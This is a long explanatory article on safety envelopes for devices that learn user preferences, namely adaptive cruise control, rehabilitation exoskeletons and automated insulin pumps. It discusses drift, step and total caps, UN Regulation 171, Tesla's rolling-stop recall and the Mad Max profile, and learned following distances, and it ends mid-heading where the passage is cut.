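# Safety envelopes for physical systems that adapt continuously to user preferences

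## How devices learn what their users like, and how that can go wrong

A safety envelope is the set of speeds, distances, forces or doses within which a device must stay, whatever its user prefers. It is easier to define for a device that behaves the same way every day than for one that keeps making small adjustments to suit its user. A learned setting is a value that such a device adjusts by itself, based on the user's behaviour, feedback or measurements. Preference-driven drift occurs when following the user's preferences gradually moves a device's behaviour away from its approved starting point. Each change can be small and welcome, but together they can lead to a speed, force or dose that nobody approved.

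### Three devices

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver has set and slows it when a slower vehicle is in front. It measures the car's speed with the speedometer and the distance to the vehicle ahead with a forward sensor, typically radar, and controls the throttle and brakes. Drivers can prefer a higher speed, a shorter following distance or gentler braking. Most systems hold the following distance as a time gap, which is the distance divided by the car's speed. At 100 km/h, a time gap of 2.0 s is about 56 m. According to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), human drivers keep gaps of 1 to 2 s, and ISO 15622, the international standard for these systems, gives a range of 0.8 to 2.2 s.

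A powered rehabilitation exoskeleton is a motorised frame worn on the legs. Atalante, built by the company Wandercraft, has 12 motor-driven joints and lets a person with impaired legs walk without crutches. It follows walking patterns that engineers compute in advance. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) describes one controller that drives each joint towards its target position and another that corrects those targets using the machine's measured state. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) adjusted Atalante's step length (8 to 18 cm), step duration (0.85 to 1.15 s) and step width (25 to 30 cm) to what the wearer found comfortable. Lighter exoskeletons add a push at the hip or ankle while the wearer does the walking, and the wearer may prefer a stronger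 push or different timing.

An automated insulin pump gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, who need it to lower their blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves their glucose high, and too much can lower it so far that they need someone else's help. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Forlenza, Buckingham and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of one such pump, the Omnipod 5, in 36 children and adults. A sensor on the body sends the pump a glucose reading every five minutes, and the pump's software then gives a very small dose or none, depending on the glucose level and the direction it is moving. The user chooses a target glucose between 110 and 150 mg/dL and still requests a larger dose at meals. Because doses overlap for hours, the software also tracks insulin on board, its estimate of the insulin already given that is still lowering blood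 glucose.

### Why devices adapt

Fixed settings suit few people. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (2026), Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues gave 11 people a hip exoskeleton with its peak torque (turning force) fixed at 12 newton metres and let them tune four timings with a thumbstick. The participants settled on a favourite in about 11 minutes, and their preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride. Makers also cannot predict the right setting from a person's build. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022) describes an ankle exoskeleton trial in which height and weight had no effect on what wearers preferred.

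Drivers can benefit greatly when a car learns their preferences. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) put 43 drivers in a simulator with a Porsche cruise function that slows for bends and speed limits. One version learned from each pedal press and change of set speed, and adjusted how it drove the same road the next time. Drivers overrode the fixed version for 54.7% of the driving time and the learning version for 23.0%. Their satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone drove the fixed version first, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

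Not all the evidence supports this. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, a pilot study of a gait robot, participants rated personalised and standard walking patterns similarly.

But a device that does not adapt is also a safety risk, because users who dislike it switch it off or work around it. *An FPGA-Based Neuro-Fuzzy Sensor for Personalized Driving Assistance* describes drivers who get so many warnings from cautious following-distance settings that they ignore them or disengage the system. SmartGuard, the software in one family of insulin pumps, reduces a meal dose when it predicts low glucose, and users cannot turn that function off. Insulin needs change over the course of a pregnancy, and the reduced dose is often too small for pregnant users. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement from Italian diabetes societies, therefore describes entering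 10 to 70% more carbohydrate than the meal contains to get a larger dose. The limit still applies, but the pump is calculating from false data. *Fully closed-loop systems* recounts that some people with diabetes went further and built their own automated systems years before any company sold one.

### Picked settings, learned settings and new software

A driver who presses a button for a shorter following distance knowingly makes a choice, usually from a short menu. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) finds that personalisation in cars is often limited to a few preset distances or modes such as "Sport" and "Eco", and that continuous learning is still a goal. The maker can test every option on a short menu before sale and leave out any that fail, and this control provides most of the safeguard.

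Nobody chooses the value of a learned setting, and it may be different next week. Each time the wearer replaces the Omnipod 5's disposable pump, at most three days after the last change, the software re-estimates how much background insulin that person needs. Automated dosing no longer depends on the rates the user programmed. When the possible values form a continuous range, they can't all be tested individually, so the safeguard has to limit both the value and how fast it can change, and keep a record that somebody can inspect.

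New software from the maker can change anything, including the learning rule and the bounds on it. For example, OpenAPS, a home-built insulin system, at first relied on users to announce their meals. When users asked for better control after eating, the developers extended the algorithm to give rapid, small extra doses and to respond to glucose rises that no announced meal explained. After that update, a person could receive insulin on a different pattern without having changed any personal setting. A limit in the old software can't protect against such changes, because the new version may not contain it. Updates like this need checks outside the device, including new testing before release and, for a regulated product, the regulator's consent.

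### How drift arises

As users get used to a setting, they ask for more. In the University of Michigan trial, wearers chose the size and timing of the ankle push on a touch-screen grid without knowing what the axes meant. First-time users wanted more assistance as the session went on, and people with earlier exoskeleton experience wanted much more than the beginners did. Part of this change is users learning to use the device, and the device should adapt to it. But familiarity also raises ratings regardless of the setting. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, comfort scores rose from the first trial to the last whichever walking pattern the robot imposed. If software treated the rise as an effect of its latest adjustment, it would keep adjusting in the same direction for no reason.

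The user's alertness can also change. *Behavior Change over Time When Driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* followed ten volunteers for four weeks and measured how often they took both hands off the wheel or handled electronics. The odds of these behaviors rose from the first two weeks to the last two, and rose more with cruise control on than in manual driving, although phone handling on its own increased only in manual driving. Ten people are too few for the result to be conclusive. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* cites four-week trials that found a similar pattern under partial automation, but the systems dated from 2017 and monitored drivers differently from newer ones. If the pattern holds, drivers would become slower to notice trouble as the car shortened its following gap.

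Feedback mostly measures comfort. Lewis-Evans, De Waard and Brookhuis's *That's close enough* (2010) asked drivers to rate risk, effort and comfort at a range of time gaps. Ratings of risk and difficulty were low or nil at long gaps and began to climb only at around 2.0 s. A system learning from such ratings could therefore shorten the gap to about that point without drivers objecting. Comparisons have a related weakness. In the exoskeleton method of Tucker and colleagues, wearers say whether each walk was better than the last, which ranks two settings without establishing that either is acceptable. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), a study of nine healthy adults, also asked wearers to rate each setting as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable. This lets wearers reject a setting, but only for problems they can feel.

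Some preferences are plainly unsafe, and software that learns faithfully from drivers who set their cruise control above the speed limit will learn to speed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, reported in *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) that many drivers choose such speeds. The Hill's *Study links adaptive cruise control to increased crash risk* reports that the 40 drivers in that study sped 95% of the time with the system on and 77% without it.

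Devices also misread their users. The cruise function that Schwager and colleagues tested learned from every intervention, including accidental ones, and drivers found the mistakes irritating and hard to overwrite. The car could also travel faster than the speed shown on the display because of a correction the driver had made on an earlier lap. These errors reflect uncertainty about what a correction means. Many personalised systems copy how a person drives by hand, but of four earlier studies that the Porsche team reviewed, two found that people want a car to drive as they do and two found that they prefer it to drive more defensively. Users of insulin delivery systems can also mislead them deliberately. One woman interviewed for *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* entered carbohydrates she had not eaten so that her home-built system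 would dose "a little more aggressively". If a pump also learns from its dosing history, the false entries become part of the data it learns from.

Finally, the right setting changes with the user's body and surroundings. Another woman in the same study needed a lot more insulin for at least a week before each period. A dose learned during that time would be too high afterwards. Weather can also change the following distance a driver prefers. In *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?* (Saffarian, Happee and de Winter, 2012), 27 people in a simulator followed a car travelling at a steady 80 km/h. Driving by hand, they stayed an average of 59 m behind it in clear air and 26 m in fog. When their own car controlled the distance in fog, they felt least at risk when the lead car was just close enough to see. The researchers do not think this irrational, since seeing the car ahead made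 steering smoother, and they advise drivers in fog to slow down rather than drop back. Software that learns the 26 m gap without recording the fog will also apply it on a clear day.

### A year of small steps

A device can change a setting substantially through steps that are each small enough to go unnoticed. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a driver starts with a preferred time gap of 2.0 s and the device shortens it by 5% every month. After twelve months the gap is 2.0 × 0.95¹² = 1.08 s. At 100 km/h, the distance to the car ahead has fallen from about 56 m to 30 m. The largest monthly change, in the first month, was 0.10 s, or less than 3 m.

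*Tradeoffs between safe/comfortable headways versus mobility-enhancing headways in an automated driving environment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a small simulator pilot in which male students felt no discomfort until the automated car followed roughly 4 to 10% closer than they did by hand. A 5% step is near that threshold. The three groups of students, which differed in how cautious they were, wanted to take over only when the distance had shrunk by about 30 to 45%. The year's total here is 46%, which would have made all three groups want to take over if it had come in a single step. Whether drivers would notice the same total in monthly steps depends on whether their sense of a normal distance shifts along with the device. The pilot doesn't show whether this happens, because it compared each distance with the driver's own starting habit.

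### The parts of an envelope

A hard limit is a boundary of the safety envelope that neither the user nor the learning software can move, such as a minimum time gap of 0.8 s. In the example above, this limit would have no effect for 17 months, so learned settings also need tighter restraints inside the envelope. A step cap is the largest change a learned setting may make in one update. A total cap is the furthest it may move from its approved starting value. The table continues the invented example with a step cap of 0.05 s a month or a total cap of 0.4 s.

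| Time gap after | No cap | Step cap only | Total cap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.47 s | 1.70 s | 1.60 s |
| 12 months | 1.08 s | 1.40 s | 1.60 s |
| 18 months | 0.79 s | 1.10 s | 1.60 s |

The step cap buys time for somebody to notice. Only the total cap stops the drift.

These restraints belong in a separate part of the software. A learning layer proposes what the user seems to want, and a fixed layer, which never learns, accepts the proposal, trims it or refuses it. *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. The software keeps a table of the distance a driver prefers at each speed and updates it after the driver brakes or accelerates. It then keeps every entry between a fixed minimum and maximum time gap, in case an emergency or a driver's mistake has produced an absurd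 value. Five people drove with the system in a simulator, and the study measured how often they used the pedals, so it demonstrates the design but does not measure its safety.

Trimming the table limits only the gap the car aims for. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the actual gap can fall well below an acceptable learned setting. The fixed layer therefore also needs a safety filter, software that checks each command and changes it if it would take the device outside the envelope. The filter might replace gentle braking with hard braking in a car, or cut a pump's insulin dose because insulin from earlier doses is still active.

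A hard limit also has to be safe for prolonged use, because many people will choose it immediately. When Forlenza and colleagues let participants choose their own target glucose for five days, children spent 56% of the time and adults 49% at 110 mg/dL, the lowest target the pump's manufacturer allowed. Nobody had severe low blood sugar during the trial, and the children's glucose control was best at that setting, so the choice was sensible.

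## Deciding which settings the user may move

Participants in the Omnipod 5 trial could choose a target glucose between 110 and 150 mg/dL. Before choosing those limits, the manufacturer had to decide whether users could move the target at all. The maker of any adaptive device must first make the same decision for each setting, which can be free, bounded, or fixed. A free setting can take any value the device offers, because the maker has checked that all of them are acceptable. A bounded setting can move between hard limits, and if the device learns it, a step cap and a total cap apply inside those limits. A fixed setting stays where the maker or a clinician put it, and neither the user nor the learning software can change it.

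### Four questions

How freely a user may move a setting should depend on who bears the harm if the value is wrong. Someone wearing an exoskeleton can accept the risk of sore muscles for themselves, but a driver who likes a short following distance also accepts a risk for the people in the car ahead, who haven't agreed to it. When other people bear the harm, the user's preference isn't enough to justify a value, and the setting needs limits.

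Whether the user should be allowed to move a setting depends partly on whether they can feel the harm coming. An ankle push that is too strong is unpleasant at the next step, and the wearer can turn it down. Drivers get much less warning when they follow too closely. In the study by Lewis-Evans and colleagues, drivers reported little or no risk until the time gap had shrunk to around 2.0 s. People who receive too much insulin get no warning until their glucose has started to fall.

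Whether the user may move a setting should depend partly on whether its effects can be undone. Someone wearing a walking-assist device who dislikes a long step can take a shorter one next. But insulin can't be taken back out of the body, although sugar can counter it, and a crash can't be undone. This matters especially for learned settings, because learning from feedback means trying a value and correcting it after a bad result, which only works where a bad result does little lasting damage.

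If the law already fixes a value, the user's preference should not override it. A speed limit, for example, applies even to drivers who would prefer to go faster. The law can also impose a duty that isn't a number, such as stopping at a stop sign, and a designer who thinks of an envelope as a set of numbers can easily leave it out.

Users can be free to move a setting if any harm falls on them, they can feel and reverse it in time, and no law applies. If any of these conditions fails, the setting usually needs bounds. A setting should be fixed when the law requires a particular value or when the value is a matter of fact rather than preference. For example, assumed insulin duration, the number of hours for which a pump counts a dose as still active, is an estimate of how a body handles insulin. Users who want bigger doses also have a reason to enter a false duration, as some already enter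 false carbohydrate amounts.

| Setting | Who bears the harm? | Can the user feel it coming? | Can anyone undo it? | Does law fix a value? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Occupants and other road users | Poorly: the speedometer shows speed, not risk | The speed, but not a crash | Yes, the speed limit | Bounded |
| Time gap | Occupants and people in nearby vehicles | Only at short gaps | The gap, but not a crash | In some countries | Bounded |
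| Assist force | The wearer | A strong push, yes; slow strain, no | Mostly, unless the wearer falls | No | Bounded |
| Step length | The wearer | Yes, as discomfort or poor balance | At the next step, unless the wearer falls | No | Free among walking patterns the maker has checked |
| Target glucose | The user | Often late | Partly | No, but the regulator reviews the range | Bounded |
| Assumed insulin duration | The user | No: the effect comes hours later | Partly | No | Fixed, unless a clinician changes it |

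Some of these results are debatable. The wearer can set step length freely only because engineers compute the walking patterns in advance. If the software could generate new patterns, a bad one could make the wearer fall, so step length would need bounds.

Many settings are also riskier in one direction than in the other. A driver can usually choose a lower maximum speed or a longer time gap without endangering anyone, so a rule can limit only higher speeds and shorter gaps. Assist force is harder to limit in just one direction, because a wearer who relies on it may stumble if it weakens.

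### How UN Regulation 171 treats speed and following distance

Regulators have classified two of these settings for cars. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations commission that harmonises vehicle rules, covers systems that steer the car and control its speed while the driver supervises. In countries that apply it, manufacturers use it to get type approval, an authority's approval of a design before sale.

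The regulation makes speed a bounded setting. The driver must be able to set a maximum speed, and the car must try to detect the road's speed limit and display any limit it detects. The car must use one of these two numbers as the maximum speed up to which it controls itself. The text doesn't prohibit a driver from setting a maximum above the detected limit, but the car must give at least a visual signal when it exceeds that limit. The system may not assist above the highest speed limit in the country where the car is driving.

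Suppose the national maximum is 120 km/h and a driver on a 90 km/h road sets 100. The car may drive at 100, and it signals that it is over the limit. When the limit drops to 70, the car's maximum must also drop to 70 automatically, and a driver who wants to go faster has to raise it again. A driver who had chosen 60 would stay at 60. The regulation also lets makers have the driver confirm or reject a change of maximum before it takes effect, but it doesn't explain how this fits with the automatic reduction.

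Makers are not allowed to let the driver set a default offset, which is a standing instruction to exceed every detected speed limit by some margin. A standing offset is worse than a single choice because it also applies on roads the driver may not have thought about when setting it. A driver might choose an offset of 10 km/h on a motorway, where going from 120 to 130 km/h raises the car's kinetic energy by 17%. Outside a school, the same offset takes the car from 30 to 40 km/h and raises its kinetic energy by 78%.

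The ban mentions only offsets that the driver sets. Software could produce the same result by learning from pedal presses to drive 10 km/h over the limit. On a plain reading, the regulation excludes this too, because the car's maximum may come only from the driver's setting or the detected limit, and a learned offset is neither. A small margin can be allowed as a technical tolerance, for example for speedometer error, but the manufacturer must declare it to the approval authority.

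The rules on following distance are much lighter. The system must help the driver keep whatever distance national traffic rules require. Makers of cars and light vans can satisfy this without setting a minimum gap, either by displaying the current headway setting whenever the system is active or by telling the driver, when the system first becomes active after the vehicle starts, if the setting is below 2 seconds.

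For a learned time gap, the choice between a start-up message and a permanent display matters. In the invented example of a gap that shrinks by 5% a month, the start-up message would appear from the first month, and its wording could be the same at 1.9 s as at 1.08 s. Drivers would probably stop noticing it. A permanent display would at least change as the gap shrinks, if it can show steps of 0.1 s.

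UNECE has since adopted two series of amendments. The first has been binding since 26 September 2025, according to United Nations (2025). UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) summarises it as allowing manoeuvres that the system starts by itself and fewer requests to keep hands on the wheel. The first series also covers string stability, meaning that a small change of speed doesn't grow as it passes back along a line of cars. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of the second series, and UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) lists speed limit assistance and headway assistance among that series' subjects. If countries get the same six months to object as they did for the first, the second series will take effect around the end of 2026. The clauses described here come from the original 2024 text, so anyone assessing a newer car should check which series its approval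 falls under.

### The dispute over the speed rule

The freedom to set a speed above the detected limit was controversial. UNECE's *DCAS* (2023) records the working party's debate on the draft. OICA, the international association of carmakers, wanted the driver to decide. It argued that a car can misread the limit, that signs and roads have shortcomings, that some situations are ambiguous, and that speedometer error and the flow of traffic also matter. The European Transport Safety Council saw no justification for setting a higher speed and wanted cars to enforce the detected limit, though it would let drivers override the limit by pressing the accelerator.

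The European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented evidence that roads on which vehicles travel at very different speeds have more crashes. It concluded that managing speed works better when it applies to all vehicles than to a few. On this view, holding only the assisted cars to the limit could increase the differences in speed. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom supported option 1, which the Centre's evidence favoured, and Norway supported option 2. The options are identified only by number in the record, but the adopted text and the list of objectors indicate that option 1 left the choice with the driver. The working party agreed on option 1 and noted the positions of Norway and ETSC.

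OICA was right that cars misread limits. The European Union's rule on intelligent speed assistance, a related technology that helps drivers keep to the limit, lists missing, vandalised and misplaced signs, bad weather and complicated restrictions as reasons to keep the driver responsible. But a driver can correct for a misread sign where it occurs by overriding the system with the accelerator, without needing a setting that stays in force afterwards. ETSC (2017) had recommended such an override years earlier, giving the example of a driver overtaking a lorry when the limit drops. It forecast that mass adoption of speed assistance would cut collisions by 30% and deaths by 20%.

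The evidence on speed differences supports keeping pace with other traffic, not following the driver's preference. Where most traffic keeps to the limit, a driver who prefers to go 10 km/h faster adds to the differences. The argument also weakens as more cars carry these systems, because more of the traffic then holds to the limit. The ban on default offsets gives ETSC part of what it wanted, since drivers who want to exceed a new, lower limit have to choose to do so again.

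### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla once bounded a function carefully and still had to withdraw it. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, is the company's system for steering, accelerating and braking on most roads. Despite the name, the driver has to supervise it constantly. On 20 October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to the limited group of customers who had early access to the beta version. The update introduced a "rolling stop", which let the car pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach without coming to a complete stop. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

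1. The function was on in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. The car detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. The car detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. Visibility was sufficient as the car approached.
7. Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

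If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. If they all held, it rolled through at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph.

These conditions form a fairly detailed safety envelope, with a speed ceiling, an exclusion for fast roads and a requirement that the junction look clear. They leave out the legal duty to stop, which applies even at an empty junction. Asking whether the law already fixes the value would have moved the function from bounded to fixed, because the only lawful speed at the stop line is zero. Two of the seven conditions also depended on the car detecting other people. If it missed a cyclist, it would treat the junction as clear and roll through, whereas a full stop would give the driver and the car more time to catch the error.

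The function was available for 15 months. Tesla discussed it with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January it decided on what it called a voluntary recall, covering 53,822 Model S, 3, X and Y cars. The remedy was another software update, due to start in early February, that disabled the rolling stop without a workshop visit. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the function.

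The report listed the defect as present in 100% of the recalled cars, although the function worked only where someone had turned it on. The defect was therefore the option itself. Drivers who turned it on were agreeing to behaviour that also affected other people at the junction, who had not agreed to it.

### The Mad Max profile

In October 2025 Tesla again offered drivers a more aggressive car, this time as a driving style they could choose. Version 14.1.2 of FSD added a speed profile called Mad Max, a name Tesla had first used for a driving mode in 2018. According to the release notes that Electrek quoted, it had higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than Hurry, previously the fastest profile. According to the notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, FSD picks a speed based on the driver's profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic; this speed may differ from the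 limit, and the driver is responsible for it at all times.

Notebookcheck reported that Tesla's Mad Max mode could drive at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) on highways. The highest speed limit in the United States is also 85 mph, on a toll road in Texas, so a ceiling at the national maximum, like the one in UN Regulation 171, would not have slowed the mode on any other road. Notebookcheck also expected the mode to stop fully at stop signs, but Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* mentions early reports of cars rolling through them and driving above the speed limit.

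The same generation of software removed drivers' control over the car's maximum speed. An owner wrote in *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025), filed with NHTSA in October 2025, that version 13 had let drivers cap the speed at a chosen margin above the limit, such as 10% or 15%, and that version 14 no longer did. The owner said that even the Standard profile now often sped on highways and changed lanes aggressively. This is one unverified account of how the car drove, but other reporting confirms that the control is gone. In August 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had called a driver-set maximum an "anti pattern" and that the company had no plans to restore it.

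Neither version would comply with the 2024 text of UN Regulation 171, which does not apply in the United States. The regulation bans default offsets, and version 13's margin was one. It also requires that the driver be able to set a maximum speed, which version 14 does not allow, according to these reports. The old control did let a cautious driver set a small margin and know that the car would not choose a larger one.

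The five profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, also bundle several settings together. Each one determines the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes, so a driver can't ask for brisk lane changes at a lawful speed. IT之家 also describes the profiles changing from one software update to the next, sometimes considerably, with some owners finding Standard too fast and others finding that Mad Max drove below the limit. A driver who picked Standard in the spring has therefore not agreed to whatever it does in the autumn. It would be safer to sort each setting in a bundle separately, and to set a numerical limit on speed that stays the same when the profile changes.

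### What the US regulator asked

Within weeks, Shepardson of Reuters reported that NHTSA was in contact with Tesla to gather information about Mad Max, and that the agency considered the person behind the wheel fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Tesla didn't immediately answer Reuters, but it reposted a social media message that praised the mode for weaving through traffic and recommended it to people running late.

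NHTSA had already opened a formal investigation of FSD, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), on 7 October. It covered an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports involved cars running red lights or entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

On 3 December NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The agency asked which warnings FSD gives before an action that may break a traffic law. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation and for Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The letter defines the alleged defect as violations involving red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and railway crossings. It does not list speeding or mention Mad Max.

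Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. The company said it could process about ten incidents a week, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the final deadline for the crash-by-crash answers to 17 April. The agency had stepped up an FSD investigation by July, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that this was a separate investigation about poor visibility. By early December 2026, the Mad Max inquiry appeared to have produced no recall or public finding.

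Complaints about speed have continued. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, reported that FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where a Belgian road-safety group tested it around Brussels. Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, described study results that included misidentified road signs as well as speeding. A car can exceed a limit because it misread the sign or because its software tolerates the higher speed, and better detection fixes only the misreadings.

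### Is it enough that the driver is responsible?

Tesla, in its release notes, and NHTSA, in its statement, both answer worries about Mad Max by saying that a supervising driver remains responsible. They have a good case, because speeding is among the easiest FSD errors for an attentive driver to correct. The car displays its speed, which changes gradually compared with a swerve, and the driver can brake or switch the system off at any moment. The driver can also recognise a roadworks sign that the car has missed.

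The reply depends on drivers being attentive, but the introduction to UN Regulation 171 warns that the better such a system is, the more drivers may trust it and the less they may supervise it over time. It adds that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly detect a wandering mind. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports on a driver who blamed the car after police in Colorado caught them speeding. This is only one case, and the excuse does not change who pays the fine, but a driver who thinks that way is not supervising the speed.

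Responsibility also means less without a matching control. A driver who wants to obey the limit in version 14 can choose a slower profile, but the profile doesn't guarantee a speed, so the driver has to watch the speed and intervene whenever it is too high. Owners told IT之家 that unsuitable speeds often made them disengage the system. Restoring a driver-set maximum would make the reply much more convincing, because drivers could again cap the speed they are responsible for.

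NHTSA has not treated the driver's responsibility as conclusive either. When it opened the 2025 investigation, it said that the driver is fully responsible at all times, but that it would examine whether FSD sometimes acts too unexpectedly for the driver to supervise it. Drivers were just as responsible in 2022, and Tesla still had to disable the rolling stop. A later recall of about 363,000 cars, described in CBT News' *U.S. safety regulators scrutinize changes to Tesla's autonomous vehicles*, was partly about FSD failing to react to changes in the speed limit.

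The rule that the driver is responsible mostly settles who is to blame after a car hits a pedestrian. It makes a collision less likely only if the prospect of blame makes the driver more careful, and the maker may be encouraging the opposite by offering a mode for people in a hurry.

Some of Tesla's cars no longer have a supervising driver. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers a petition alleging that the company's Robotaxis, an estimated 1,000 vehicles with an automated driving system, speed in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition, and it lists no crashes. The allegation is unproven, but if it is correct, no driver was there to choose a lower speed or brake, and only a software limit could have slowed the car.

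## Bounding speed and following distance in adaptive cruise control

Limiting speed takes only a few lines of software. The cruise control compares the driver's set speed with every ceiling that applies, such as the country's highest legal speed, and uses the lowest. *A performance-centered design method for adaptive cruise control system* (2024) adds a ceiling for bends. In a bend of radius R, a car at speed v accelerates sideways at v²/R, so a limit on sideways acceleration also limits speed. If the limit is 3 m/s² and the radius is 200 m, the car may do at most √(3 × 200) = 24.5 m/s (88 km/h), even if the driver has set a higher speed.

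Following distance is harder to limit than speed, because the safe value depends on how hard the car ahead might brake, and no sensor can measure that in advance. In a personalised cruise control, the target distance is also learned, so it can change from one trip to the next.

### How a car learns a following distance

The system that Zhao and colleagues built fills and corrects its table of preferred distances in six steps:

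1. While the driver follows another car by hand, the software records speed and distance and sends them to a server.
2. The server applies inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, which is a score for each situation, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Here the reward is a weighted sum of functions of speed and distance, and the server estimates the weights.
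3. For each speed, the server enters the distance with the highest reward in the table, and then smooths the table.
4. When cruise control is on, a controller compares the actual distance with the table and accelerates or brakes to reduce the difference.
5. If the driver presses the accelerator to get closer or the brake to drop back, the software waits for the driver to release the pedal. It then estimates the distance the driver wanted and moves the table towards it around that speed.
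6. After the trip, the server uses these corrections to refine the reward.

The fifth step involves some guesswork because the distance at which drivers release the pedal may not be the one they want. They often release it before they reach that distance, or get there through several presses. The software therefore adjusts its estimate if the car is still closing on the one ahead, and it ignores very short presses.

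A second paper by Zhao, Liao and colleagues, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gaussian Process Regression-based Real-time Framework*, spreads each correction through the table with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth curve through scattered points and estimates how uncertain the curve is. The first version used a simple moving average.

The pseudo-code in both papers should be checked before it is copied, because it compares the preferred distance in metres directly with the minimum and maximum time gaps in seconds. Taken literally, a minimum of 1 s becomes a minimum of 1 m. The first paper's pseudo-code also accepts short pedal presses and rejects long ones, the opposite of what its text describes. The second paper corrects this, but it trims only the driver's corrected point to the limits, before fitting the curve. A fitted curve can dip below the points it passes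 near, so the trimming should come last and cover the whole table.

### What drivers gained

In the simulator test, each of the five drivers first drove manually for four 300-second periods, at average speeds from 5 to 30 m/s. Each then supervised the cruise control on one familiar speed pattern and one new one. The two papers report identical figures for the controllers that appear in both, so they appear to describe the same experiment.

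| Controller | Time on the pedals | Interventions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Preset time gap | 20.3% | 10.7 |
| Preset gap, corrected by moving average | 8.2% | 6.3 |
| Preset gap, corrected by Gaussian process | 9.5% | 4.6 |
| Table from past driving | 14.5% | 6.4 |
| Table from past driving, corrected by moving average | 7.5% | 4.1 |
| Table from past driving, corrected by Gaussian process | 5.9% | 4.3 |

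Most of the gain comes from the online corrections. Adding them to a preset gap cut the time drivers spent on the pedals by more than half, while learning only from past driving cut it by less than a third. This matters for safety because the corrections are the part that keeps changing after the maker finishes testing.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the learning systems, because drivers could choose a preset gap of only 1, 3 or 4 s, and two of those are longer than any gap in the 0.8 to 2.2 s range of ISO 15622. Learning also didn't help every driver. On the new speed pattern, one driver intervened 5.7 times a minute with the preset gap and 12.7 times with the most elaborate system.

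Past manual driving may be a weak guide to the gap people want from adaptive cruise control. Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025), in *From Manual to Automated Driving*, tested 28 people in a simulator and found that they generally preferred a longer gap under cruise control than they kept by hand, although this depended on their driving style. A table copied from manual driving would then start with gaps that are too short. Li and Yang (2025), in a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars, point out that people also adapt their time gap to circumstances other than speed, which a table of distance by speed cannot represent.

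Coarse data can also make a learned preference too vague to set a minimum following distance. *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, by Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, applied inverse reinforcement learning to ordinary driving by 42 people in Michigan, and sorted speeds and distances into 25 combinations. One driver was most comfortable between 24 and 48 m behind the next car at 28 to 33 m/s. That combination covers time gaps from 0.7 to 1.7 s, which range from below the ISO minimum to fairly ordinary. A preference this vague needs a separate minimum distance, which the study's controller includes.

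A designer could instead ask drivers for their own lower limit on following distance. U.S. DOT's *Pilot Study Tested Adaptive Cruise Control Technology with Nine Test Speeds* (2023) describes experiments with 24 drivers to establish comfortable and minimally acceptable distances at speeds from 25 to 65 mph. The minimally acceptable distance could keep the software from following more closely than a driver would tolerate. But it is still a preference, and it doesn't account for how well the car can stop.

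### A filter that expects the car ahead to keep going

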